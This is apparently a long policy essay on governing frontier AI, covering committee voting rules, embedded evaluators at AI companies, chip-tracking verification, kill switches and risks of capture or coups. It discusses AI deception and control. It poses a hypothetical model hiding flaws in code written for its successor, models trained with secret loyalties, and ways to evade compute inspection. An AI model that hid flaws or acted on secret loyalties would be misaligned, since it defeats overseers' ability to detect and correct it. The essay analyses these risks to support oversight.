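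China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese institutions and co-led by a Cambridge researcher, supports a system centred on the UN. It also criticizes export controls as part of a zero-sum attitude that leaves less room for cooperation. Many developing countries may like a system that gives them an equal voice. It would also suit China, the main target of the controls, and it conflicts with Belfield's plan to reward good regulation with access to chips.

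Britain has taken a proposal to the G20, a group of large economies. The group is a sensible place to try because it includes the United States, China, India and Brazil and is much smaller than the UN. But it has no inspectors and can't bind its members, so any agreement would need a treaty or national laws to enforce it.

The United States is the largest obstacle to all of these plans. According to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19, 2026, that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A treaty that put foreign inspectors inside OpenAI would seem to be the kind of regulation he opposes.

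### Democracies first, or everyone at once

A coalition of democracies could probably agree sooner than the whole UN. Five of the founding members Forethought proposes already share intelligence with one another, and the others are important suppliers to the chip industry. Forethought also argues that a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, because each member would demand protection against the others.

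But a coalition that leaves out China repeats the vote of 1946, in which everyone agreed except the country whose agreement mattered most. It could also convince Chinese leaders that its members meant to get AGI first and use it against China. Those leaders would see little difference between a race and Forethought's plan to build larger models than anyone else so as to have time to slow down later.

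Universal membership has a stronger claim to legitimacy, but not as strong as it seems, because most people live under governments they can't vote out. It also makes secrets harder to keep, which is a serious problem for a joint project, since every member would want to know how the AGI worked. An inspectorate can safely admit many more countries, because they could vote on standards and read its conclusions without seeing the models.

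The right membership also depends on the decision. Countries with enough customers can require tests before release even if China doesn't join, because developers must pass the tests to sell in those countries. A cap on training or a long halt needs both the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments alone would cover nearly all of the most capable models, though everyone else would again have no say.

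While Washington opposes regulation, its allies could organize on their own. The European countries negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc, which strengthened their position and sped up the talks. Forethought recommends that other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States about AGI.

The coalition would do better to ask for an inspectorate than for a joint project. With an inspectorate, American companies could keep their models, so Washington would give up less. Governments could still create a joint project later if inspection failed, but it would be much harder to turn a joint project back into several independent companies. The coalition should also publish the terms on which China could join, so that Chinese leaders could see the offer was real.

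The allies may not have long to do this. Forethought points out that the United States would depend on them less if it developed its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to build AGI.

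## Votes, inspections and the power to stop a developer

Anyone who sets up an inspectorate has to decide what happens while its members disagree. A developer might have to wait until the committee approves a training run, as an aircraft maker waits for a regulator to certify a new airliner. Or the developer might be allowed to continue until the committee agrees to stop it, which is how the law treats most consumer products. Which rule applies can matter more than the number of votes a decision needs.

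### Approving a run or stopping one

Suppose a committee has nine members, and each independently favours a particular training run with probability 0.7. There are 36 ways to pick seven members out of nine, so the chance that exactly seven favour the run is 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3², or 26.7%. The chance is 15.6% for exactly eight and 4.0% for all nine, so the chance that at least seven would vote for the run is about 46%.

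| Votes needed | Chance the run goes ahead if the committee must approve it | Chance the run goes ahead unless the committee agrees to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 90% | 90% |
| Seven of nine | 46% | 99.6% |
| All nine | 4% | Over 99.99% |

In the right-hand column, the members vote on a motion to stop the run, and each supports it with probability 0.3. All nine would support it about once in 50,000 votes. So under unanimity, the same nine people with the same opinions would block almost every run if the motion were to permit it, and permit almost every run if the motion were to stop it.

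The second default is just as lenient when the members are worried. If each had a 0.7 probability of wanting to stop a run, a unanimous vote to stop it would still succeed only 4% of the time. A developer that can't avoid a committee therefore has an incentive to ask for one that must be unanimous to stop anything, and diplomats might well agree because unanimity sounds cautious.

When nine members decide by simple majority, the default makes no difference as long as everybody votes. It does matter if a motion still needs five votes when members are absent or abstain, because each missing vote helps the side that wants no decision.

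Real members wouldn't vote independently, because they would read the same inspection report and allies would tend to vote together. If all nine always agreed, the run would have a 70% chance of going ahead under every rule in the table. The calculation therefore exaggerates how much the rule matters when the evidence is clear, but a committee will probably spend most of its time on cases where the evidence is unclear.

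Requiring advance approval is practical only if there are few enough decisions to review. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of the largest training runs, with each doing one or two a year. A committee could examine all of those runs but not every chatbot update, so smaller projects would have to be free to go ahead unless the committee objected.

In urgent cases, the committee could let its inspectors order a pause that stands unless members vote to lift it. The World Trade Organization has used a strong version of this rule since 1995. If nobody appeals a trade ruling, it takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. Inspectors could do a lot of damage by mistake, so their pause might expire after 30 days unless five of the nine members voted to extend it.

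### When votes have different weights

Large countries rarely accept one vote per country in a body that can cost them money. The usual compromise is weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more than others'. But a member's power isn't proportional to its share of the votes, since a member with 52% can decide every simple-majority vote alone.

In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularized a way to measure each member's voting power, an idea Lionel Penrose had already had in 1946. The calculation starts with every combination of members that has enough votes to pass a motion. A member is decisive in a combination if the motion would fail without that member. The number of times a member is decisive, divided by the total for all members, is that member's share of the power, called the Banzhaf index.

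Suppose a committee has four members with 52, 16, 16 and 16 votes. If a motion needs 51 votes, the largest member can pass it alone and the others are never decisive, so the largest member has all the power. If a motion needs 67, the largest member needs at least one partner. Seven combinations can pass a motion: the largest member with any one of the others (three ways), with any two (three ways) or with all three (one way). The largest member is decisive in all seven. Each small member is decisive only when it is the sole partner, which happens once. Members are therefore decisive 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10 times in total, so the largest has 7/10 of the power and each small one has 1/10.

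The largest member also has a veto at that threshold, because the other three have only 48 votes. Capping its votes at 40, as the permanent Intelsat agreement did for the United States, removes the veto only if the threshold is low enough for the other three to reach without it.

| Votes held | Votes needed | Largest member's share of power | Can the other three overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 16, 16, 16 | 51 | 100% | No |
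| 52, 16, 16, 16 | 67 | 70% | No |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 51 | 50% | Yes, if they all agree |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 67 | 40% | No |

Small countries often ask for a high threshold to protect themselves from a large country. This helps them if runs need approval first, because the largest member can't start a run without a partner, although it could still block everyone else's. If the committee has to vote to stop a run, a high threshold would be a mistake, because with 67 votes needed, small countries could never halt a developer that the largest member wanted to protect.

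The index crudely assumes that every combination of members is equally likely. A country that relies on American troops, for example, may not feel free to withhold a vote that Washington needs.

In the AGI project modelled on Intelsat, votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, bringing the founders' total to 67%. If unsold shares counted in the vote total, the United States would at first need practically all of its partners to pass a major decision. If they didn't count, it would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and would need none of them. Before signing, the partners ought to settle whether unsold shares count.

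The IAEA's voting rule is much more equal. Its board has 35 member countries with one vote each, and most decisions need only a majority of those voting. No country has a veto, and each has 1/35 of the power, or 2.9%.

The UN Security Council also gives each of its 15 members one vote, but a resolution needs nine votes in favor and none against from the five permanent members. A resolution can pass with 848 different combinations of members. Each permanent member is decisive in all of them, while each of the ten temporary members is decisive in only 84. A permanent member therefore has 16.7% of the power and a temporary member 1.7%.

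An AI committee could decide by majority vote, as the IAEA does, whether a developer has broken the rules, and set a higher voting threshold for deciding how to respond. Governments might let a majority of foreign members publish a finding even if they would never let that majority shut down a data centre. Barring members from voting on their own developers would also help. The UN Security Council requires members to abstain from some votes on disputes they are involved in, but not from votes on sanctions or force, where abstention would matter most.

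### What developers would report

A committee can vote sensibly only if it knows what developers are doing, and the easiest source of that information is the developers. Under Belfield's plan, a company that declared a large training run might also have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe. The biggest data centres would send auditors regular, anonymized reports of how much they were using their chips.

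An auditor could check those reports by sending a mathematical puzzle to chips chosen at random. A busy chip can't solve it in time. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing, and could compare the result with the runs the company had declared.

It is much harder to check whether a training run is safe than whether it is happening. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before companies have made any that an auditor could test. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

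A committee would therefore have to tell developers which claims to make. "No agent in this run contacted an outside server without permission" is much more useful to an inspector than "This model is safe", because the inspector can search the records for a counterexample.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outsiders seldom had the access needed to look through those records. In October Anthropic started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations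 from AI companies or their staff.

The companies and their evaluators had already been arguing over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic's October terms looked more generous. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic could not veto publication and could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architectures. METR could tell the public whether it thought a redaction was justified.

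Anthropic had a broader right over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold material "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material.

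Redacting the evidence may be reasonable, since details of how AI speeds up research could speed up the race. But it means readers can't check the conclusion. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more useful.

METR appears to have some independence from Anthropic, its host, since it has disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

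Yet METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and how readily it contested redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". METR stood by its conclusions. A committee with a legal right to enter would not need to stay on good terms with companies to keep its access.

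OpenAI's terms are tighter. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

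Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and with selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

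The restriction on internal models is serious, because the most capable systems may spend months inside a company before anyone else sees them. OpenAI has partly compensated for it by having Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which can stop a release. An all-developer committee could insist on the same arrangement, so that its members see the full findings even if the public gets a redacted version.

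Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods used to control them, including during training and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI redact confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell the public about the refusal.

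Of the other two assessors, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he doesn't think it keeps Altman's promise.

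None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could tell the company and, subject to redaction, the public, but there is no committee for it to report to.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Evaluators can study only the systems a company shows them. To find out whether a developer or a government is hiding a training run, inspectors would have to track the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to do this, assuming that a well-funded government might be trying to cheat.

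They would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, while a developer could spread a training run across many ordinary-looking buildings. The table gives their view of the main methods as of November 2024.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Could start at once, if governments let inspectors in |
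| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Almost anything the staff know | Strong precedents |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the chips could take part in a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared | One version possible in under two years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the declaration is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
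| Sealed areas on chips for testing models | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against governments |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that inspectors could often make up for missing technology with better access. A government that refuses to admit inspectors can't fairly complain that remote monitoring isn't ready, though it can object to the risk of spying. Chips that report their location would reduce that risk, because the speed at which they answer signals from servers around the world could show roughly where they are. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

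Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to show that the computing time they can't account for is too little for a secret run. A run at the threshold in Anthropic's June framework would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month, or 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 chips × 720 hours). A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 72 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, 3.6 million remain, half of what the secret run needs.

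The data centre would pass that month's inspection. But its owner could finish the run by using the unexplained 5% again the next month, or finish it within one month by also using 5% of a second data centre. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained shares over time and across sites. A rule that exempted every data centre with fewer than 5,000 chips would leave another loophole, because several small sites could train a model together.

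The slow-connection method doesn't require inspectors to see any code. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. A chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could then serve customers efficiently but contribute little to a large training run.

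This method was designed mainly for pretraining. Reinforcement learning could weaken it, because chips then spend much of their time generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like serving customers. Scher and Thiergart accepted that future agreements might have to cover this stage too. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, so inspectors would probably need to watch it from the start.

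The secure processors would go further, with one beside each AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. The version quickest to build could be ready for existing data centres by now if somebody had started on it when the survey came out.

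Interviews need no new technology. One engineer who knows about a secret training run may reveal more than a large network of cameras, if the engineer can speak without losing a job or a visa. A committee's inspectors should not accept a rule like the one Apollo works under, which requires the company to confirm what an employee said before anyone can publish it.

### From a warning to a halt

IAEA inspectors who find a violation report it to the director general, who takes it to the board. If the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it calls on the country to fix the breach and reports it to the Security Council. The board can also withdraw the agency's help. It can recommend that the General Conference, in which every member country has a vote, suspend the country's membership privileges, which takes a two-thirds majority. But only the Security Council can impose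 sanctions that every country must apply.

Iran's case took more than four years to get that far. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors visited in early 2003 and gradually uncovered years of undeclared work, while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a settlement. In September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 countries abstaining, including Russia and China. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, this time with Russian and Chinese support. The council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed its first sanctions in December.

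Iran kept enriching uranium. After years of much heavier sanctions, it accepted strict limits in a 2015 agreement, which the United States left three years later.

The inspectors did well in this case once they knew where to look, and the board's majority rule let it act despite 12 abstentions. The delay came mostly from diplomacy and the need to persuade two countries with vetoes. An AI committee that took as long would be useless, because a developer that produced a new generation of models every six months would finish eight of them between the revelation and the first sanctions.

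A committee would need penalties it could impose by itself, beginning with mild ones. Its inspectors could first send the developer a private warning with a deadline. If the developer missed the deadline, the committee could publish its finding, which would alarm customers, insurers and investors, and then impose a fine. After that it could forbid the release of new models, order a halt to a training run, and finally withdraw the developer's licence to train large models. National laws would have to make these orders binding, because a treaty normally binds governments, not companies.

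Belfield would halt any large run that its developer had not declared. The developer and the owner of the data centre might then face penalties that depended on how much each was to blame. Punishing the owner is a good idea because a cloud company that rents out chips earns the same from legal and illegal runs, so it has little reason to risk a penalty for a customer.

Companies that refused oversight would also lose the right to build up large numbers of advanced chips. This is a strong threat over several years, but it doesn't affect the chips a company already has, so a developer in the last month of a dangerous training run could still finish it. The committee must therefore be able to skip the milder steps when the danger is serious, order an immediate halt, and debate fines afterward.

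### Who can switch off a data centre

An order to halt has to reach someone who can carry it out. The developer's engineers can end a run themselves. If they refuse, data centre staff can cut the network connection or the power. These staff often work for another company. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Both own part of Anthropic, and Google also competes with it, so neither would be neutral.

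An electricity company could disconnect the site, but data centres have backup generators, and some have their own gas turbines. Chipmakers can refuse to deliver more chips, but they usually can't turn off the ones they have already sold.

The government of the country where the data centre stands can compel all of these people. Its courts can order the operator to shut down, and its police can enter the building. Most of the leading developers' data centres are in the United States, so even a unanimous committee would rely on American officials to enforce its decision. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that a developer obeys quickly when those officials want it to.

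Data centres abroad give other governments some of this power. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is the site of a very large project involving OpenAI. But if a developer split a training run between two countries, each government could stop only its own part. The developer might also keep a copy of the unfinished model elsewhere and resume from there. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model from leaving its data centre, combined with close monitoring of everything the model does there. These measures would make shutting down a single data centre much more effective.

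In the longer run, the committee could have its own off switch. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless they receive a new digital permission every few weeks. To keep any one country from controlling the permissions, engineers could divide the key that signs them into nine parts, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any five parts would be enough to use the key, and four would reveal nothing about it.

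The hardware would then enforce the committee's voting rule, even when members couldn't agree. If five members had to sign for the chips to keep running, a deadlock would shut down every data centre the committee covered, and the hospitals and banks that depended on them would lose their AI. The chips would all stay on during a deadlock if five signatures were needed to turn them off. A sensible compromise might be to require permission only for chips with connections fast enough for large training runs. Until manufacturers make chips that can enforce the vote and governments agree to install them, only a government that can send police to a developer's data centres can stop it by force.

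## How the two designs cope with speed, deadlock and capture

Even a body that can switch off a data centre may act too late, fail to agree, give in to a government or fall under the control of one faction. The table gives the results of testing strong versions of both designs against each danger: a widened company board of 15 that can replace the chief executive, and an all-developer committee of nine whose orders legally bind every leading developer.

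| Test | Widened company board | All-developer committee |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: a developer finds that its model is dangerous, and two rivals are two months behind | Can stop its own company within days but can't stop the rivals | Can stop all three, if it meets in time |
| Deadlock: members split by region or bloc | Managers carry on as before | Runs continue or stay blocked, depending on the default |
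| State pressure: the home government orders the company to ignore the body | Must obey a lawful order, but can sue or protest | Other governments can retaliate, usually slowly |
| Capture: one faction gains control | The faction gets one company, and rivals can still resist | The faction can favour one developer, or rule them all if the committee runs the AGI |

### A lead of two months

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are building similar models, and Alder is two months ahead. Alder's engineers discover that their new model has been hiding flaws in the code it writes for its successor. They shut the model down that day, as they should under either design. The harder decisions are how long the shutdown should last and what to do about Birch and Cedar, whose models may soon have the same fault.

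If Alder has a widened board, the chief executive tells the chair, who calls a video meeting with the members in Lagos, Jakarta and São Paulo. They could vote for a halt within two or three days, but only Alder would have to obey. Birch and Cedar might learn of the halt from the news and would have no right to see the evidence. Birch's managers could decide that the fault was specific to Alder's training, a conclusion that would suit them. Two months later, Alder's managers would ask the board to lift the halt because Birch had caught up.

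Alder's board could help most by sending the evidence to Alder's rivals. Alder's managers might object that this would reveal their methods. Board members who represent people outside the company would have good reason to overrule the managers, since Birch's model could hurt those people as badly as Alder's could.

With an all-developer committee, Alder would have to report the fault, perhaps within a day. Inspectors might need two weeks to check it, because the evidence could be as ambiguous as what METR saw at Anthropic. The committee's nine members could then vote to keep all three developers below the capability level at which the fault appeared until each had shown that its own model didn't have the fault. Birch and Cedar would still be about six weeks from reaching that level. They would probably complain that the committee was punishing them for Alder's mistake, and might ask a court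 to suspend the order.

This works only if the committee can meet at short notice. If it meets once a quarter and Alder finds the fault at a random time, there is a one-in-three chance that the next meeting is more than two months away, by which time Birch and Cedar would have caught up.

AI can also improve a lot between meetings. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They define this length as the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, to 48 hours in the three months between meetings. If members put off a decision for two meetings, they would be voting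 on models that could do tasks 3.2 times as long, and after a year the tasks would be ten times as long.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked part of METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths themselves were much less certain. If the 3.6-month doubling time is wrong by 10%, the time horizon still grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 between quarterly meetings. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might have distorted the trend.

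A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

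Alder's lead could also shrink faster than expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If Birch and Cedar doubled their speed while Alder was stopped, they would catch up in one month. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leader's two strongest competitors start only a month behind.

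A committee therefore needs a rule that it must meet within about 48 hours of its inspectors asking, with deputies for members who can't attend. If the inspectors can order a temporary pause without the committee's approval, that pause should cover every run approaching the dangerous capability, including Birch's and Cedar's.

### When members split into blocs

If a board divided its 15 seats among the regions in proportion to the square root of their populations, Asia-Pacific would have six seats and the other four regions would share nine. If every region voted as a bloc, Asia-Pacific could win with any one ally, and the other regions could outvote it only by all voting together. But a single Asian bloc is unlikely because China, India and Japan often disagree. A split between American allies and everyone else seems more likely, especially over military use or access to chips.

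When a company's board can't agree, its managers normally carry on with whatever it last approved. A divided board can't dismiss the chief executive or stop a training run it has already allowed. But a court may be able to end the deadlock. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two founders could not stop fighting over how to run it.

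No court can order the sale of a deadlocked treaty organization. If appointments require every member's consent, one member may be able to stop the organization from working. The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and by December 2019 the body had too few left to hear new cases. A country that lost a trade dispute could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because no one could hear the appeal. An AI committee could avoid this by letting members stay in office until their successors arrive.

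Deadlock often leaves an organization open but useless. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined international economic organizations from 1950 onward. She counted an organization as alive if it held at least one internal meeting a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52% were alive. Nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices and some activity but achieved much less than their members had intended. The other 10% or so were essentially dead.

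The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement between North African countries, went dormant four months after its founding, although its members kept meeting until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president. Algeria tried to revive it with a summit in 2001, but it collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. The whole group did not meet again until 2012.

On these figures, a new international body has an almost 50% chance of dying or becoming a zombie. This is only a rough guide for AI, because removing trade barriers is a different job from stopping a dangerous training run. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because a committee that met once a year and made a little progress would count as alive, even though the length of tasks AI can complete had grown tenfold between meetings.

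Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of international organizations* that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer existed. This doesn't contradict Gray's lower figure, because her study covers two centuries and all kinds of organization.

According to Gray, some organizations stay active because they attract talented staff and let them make policy without constant approval from governments. An AI committee would find it hard to attract such staff, because its inspectors could earn far more at the companies they inspect. It would have to pay unusually well for an international body and choose a city where engineers want to live. Good staff may also prefer to join organizations that already work, so Gray's results don't prove that hiring them would rescue a stalled one.

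### When the home government objects

Suppose the US president orders Alder to restart its model for military use and to ignore its board. If the order is lawful, the board has to comply, because directors who knowingly make a company break the law violate their duties to it. The directors can challenge the order in court, as Anthropic did when the government named it a security risk, or resign and explain why.

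The government could also sideline the foreign members. American companies that do classified work must protect it from foreign influence. When foreigners control such a company, the government may require US citizens with security clearances to make the decisions instead. A board from 15 countries could lose its say over the models the government wanted most. A Chinese developer would be even less able to refuse its government, since Chinese courts don't overrule the Communist Party's leaders.

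A committee created by American law would face the same president. One created by treaty would have the support of other governments, but if they stopped selling chips to the United States, Alder could still use the chips it had. For a joint AGI project, Forethought proposes faster remedies. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders if technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

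These measures would protect a stored model better than a running one, because today's chips usually need the weights in usable form to run a model. Soldiers who seized an American data centre might disconnect the kill switch before anyone in Ottawa or Tokyo used it. If each government could use the switch alone, one mistaken or hacked government could shut down the whole project. But without these measures, the other eight founders would have to trust a country that hosted half of the data centres and could take them over.

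### How a committee could become a world government

A faction would gain more by taking over a committee with authority over every AGI than by taking over Alder's board, which controls one company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the body in charge of the first AGI might come to rule the world without anybody planning it.

If developers can make AGI follow instructions, someone must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the governing board of the project that built it. If that AGI quickly improved itself into something far more capable than people, the project might be able to run most of the economy, disarm every other military and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The project could still give power away, but nobody could force it to. Forethought doesn't know how fast or concentrated such progress would be, and says it holds its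 conclusions weakly.

The argument is much stronger against a committee that runs AGI than against one that only inspects it, because inspectors who can halt a training run can't order the model to disarm an army. But they could still favor one developer. If a faction stopped Birch and Cedar on a pretext and let Alder continue, Alder could gain the kind of lead that Forethought worries about.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. After a leak reveals that its best model is misaligned, government officials and company executives form an oversight committee. The outcome for humanity depends on how two members vote, because the committee votes 6–4 to continue in the ending that leads to human extinction and 6–4 to pause in the other, according to Knowt's *AI 2027* study notes.

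Even the happier ending recounted in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) gives a few people enormous power, because the superintelligence ends up aligned with the committee. Nobody elected the executives on that committee. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since written on its blog about a possible power struggle inside such a committee.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why this kind of takeover might be easier than past ones. Someone who seizes a country today needs soldiers and officials, who can stop the takeover if enough of them refuse to help. AI that does their jobs might not refuse. It could openly obey one leader, or have a secret loyalty that its makers trained into it. A small group might also have sole access to AI abilities, such as advanced hacking, that make a coup possible.

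But leaving AGI with a company's chief executive has the same danger, and fewer people may be able to object. Forethought thinks that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the directors, make a deal with them or ignore them. The AI Futures Project discussed another scenario, in which a chief executive trains secret loyalties into the company's models. The government eventually creates an oversight committee, but by then the loyalties have spread to the next model and nobody can detect them.

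Companies face one check that governments don't. As Forethought points out, a government has an army, can watch a company closely and can seize it if it becomes too powerful, so a private company is the least likely kind of AGI project to end up ruling the world. This check doesn't help if the president and the chief executive are working together, and a seizure would leave one government in sole control, probably after very hasty planning.

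The comparison also depends on how many developers are close to the lead. If Alder is years ahead, a committee of nine is better than no check on its chief executive. If Alder, Birch and Cedar are nearly level, a chief executive who attempted a takeover would face two rivals with similar AI, whereas a committee that ran all three companies' systems could attempt one without facing any such rival. This is a strong reason to let the committee stop AGI but not give it orders.

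Forethought concludes instead that taking the danger of a world government seriously makes a government-led project run by several democracies more desirable. It would limit the project to democracies partly because of a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did.

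Forethought also thinks that adding the rest of the world would gain fairly little. Going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. But this conclusion depends on comparing ratios. In absolute numbers, the smaller coalition leaves out more than seven billion people.

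### Safeguards against capture

Staggered terms slow a takeover. If three of a committee's nine members leave every two years, a faction with no seats needs two rounds of appointments to get a majority. This protects well against one bad election or a brief panic. But if METR's trend continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between those rounds. Staggering would also make a captured committee just as slow to repair.

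A rule that members can lose their seats only for cause, such as taking bribes, protects them from a government that dislikes their votes, but how well it protects them depends on the court that enforces it. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the treaty organization that inspects chemical weapons sites, in the middle of his term. Member countries dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but his successor already had the job. An AI committee's rules should let members stay in office until a tribunal has ruled, unless they pose an obvious security risk. Terms should still be fixed, so that constituencies can decline to renew members who ignore them.

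Published reasons make favouritism easier to spot. If a committee stopped Birch over a fault it had tolerated at Alder, outsiders could compare the two decisions. Companies will insist on keeping some evidence secret, as Anthropic did with METR. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A committee could publish a similar table for every halt and name each member who voted for the halt. This safeguard is weakest for the most advanced models, because companies would keep the most evidence secret in those cases.

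Separate inspectors are probably the most valuable safeguard, because they help against both kinds of abuse. They can publish what they found even if a faction outvotes them to protect a dangerous developer. If the rules require them to find a fault before a long halt, a faction can't impose one to ruin a safe developer. This works only if the committee doesn't hire the inspectors or control their budget. A levy on computing power, at a rate fixed in the founding law, could pay for them. One government might still pressure both bodies, particularly if most of the inspectors were its citizens.

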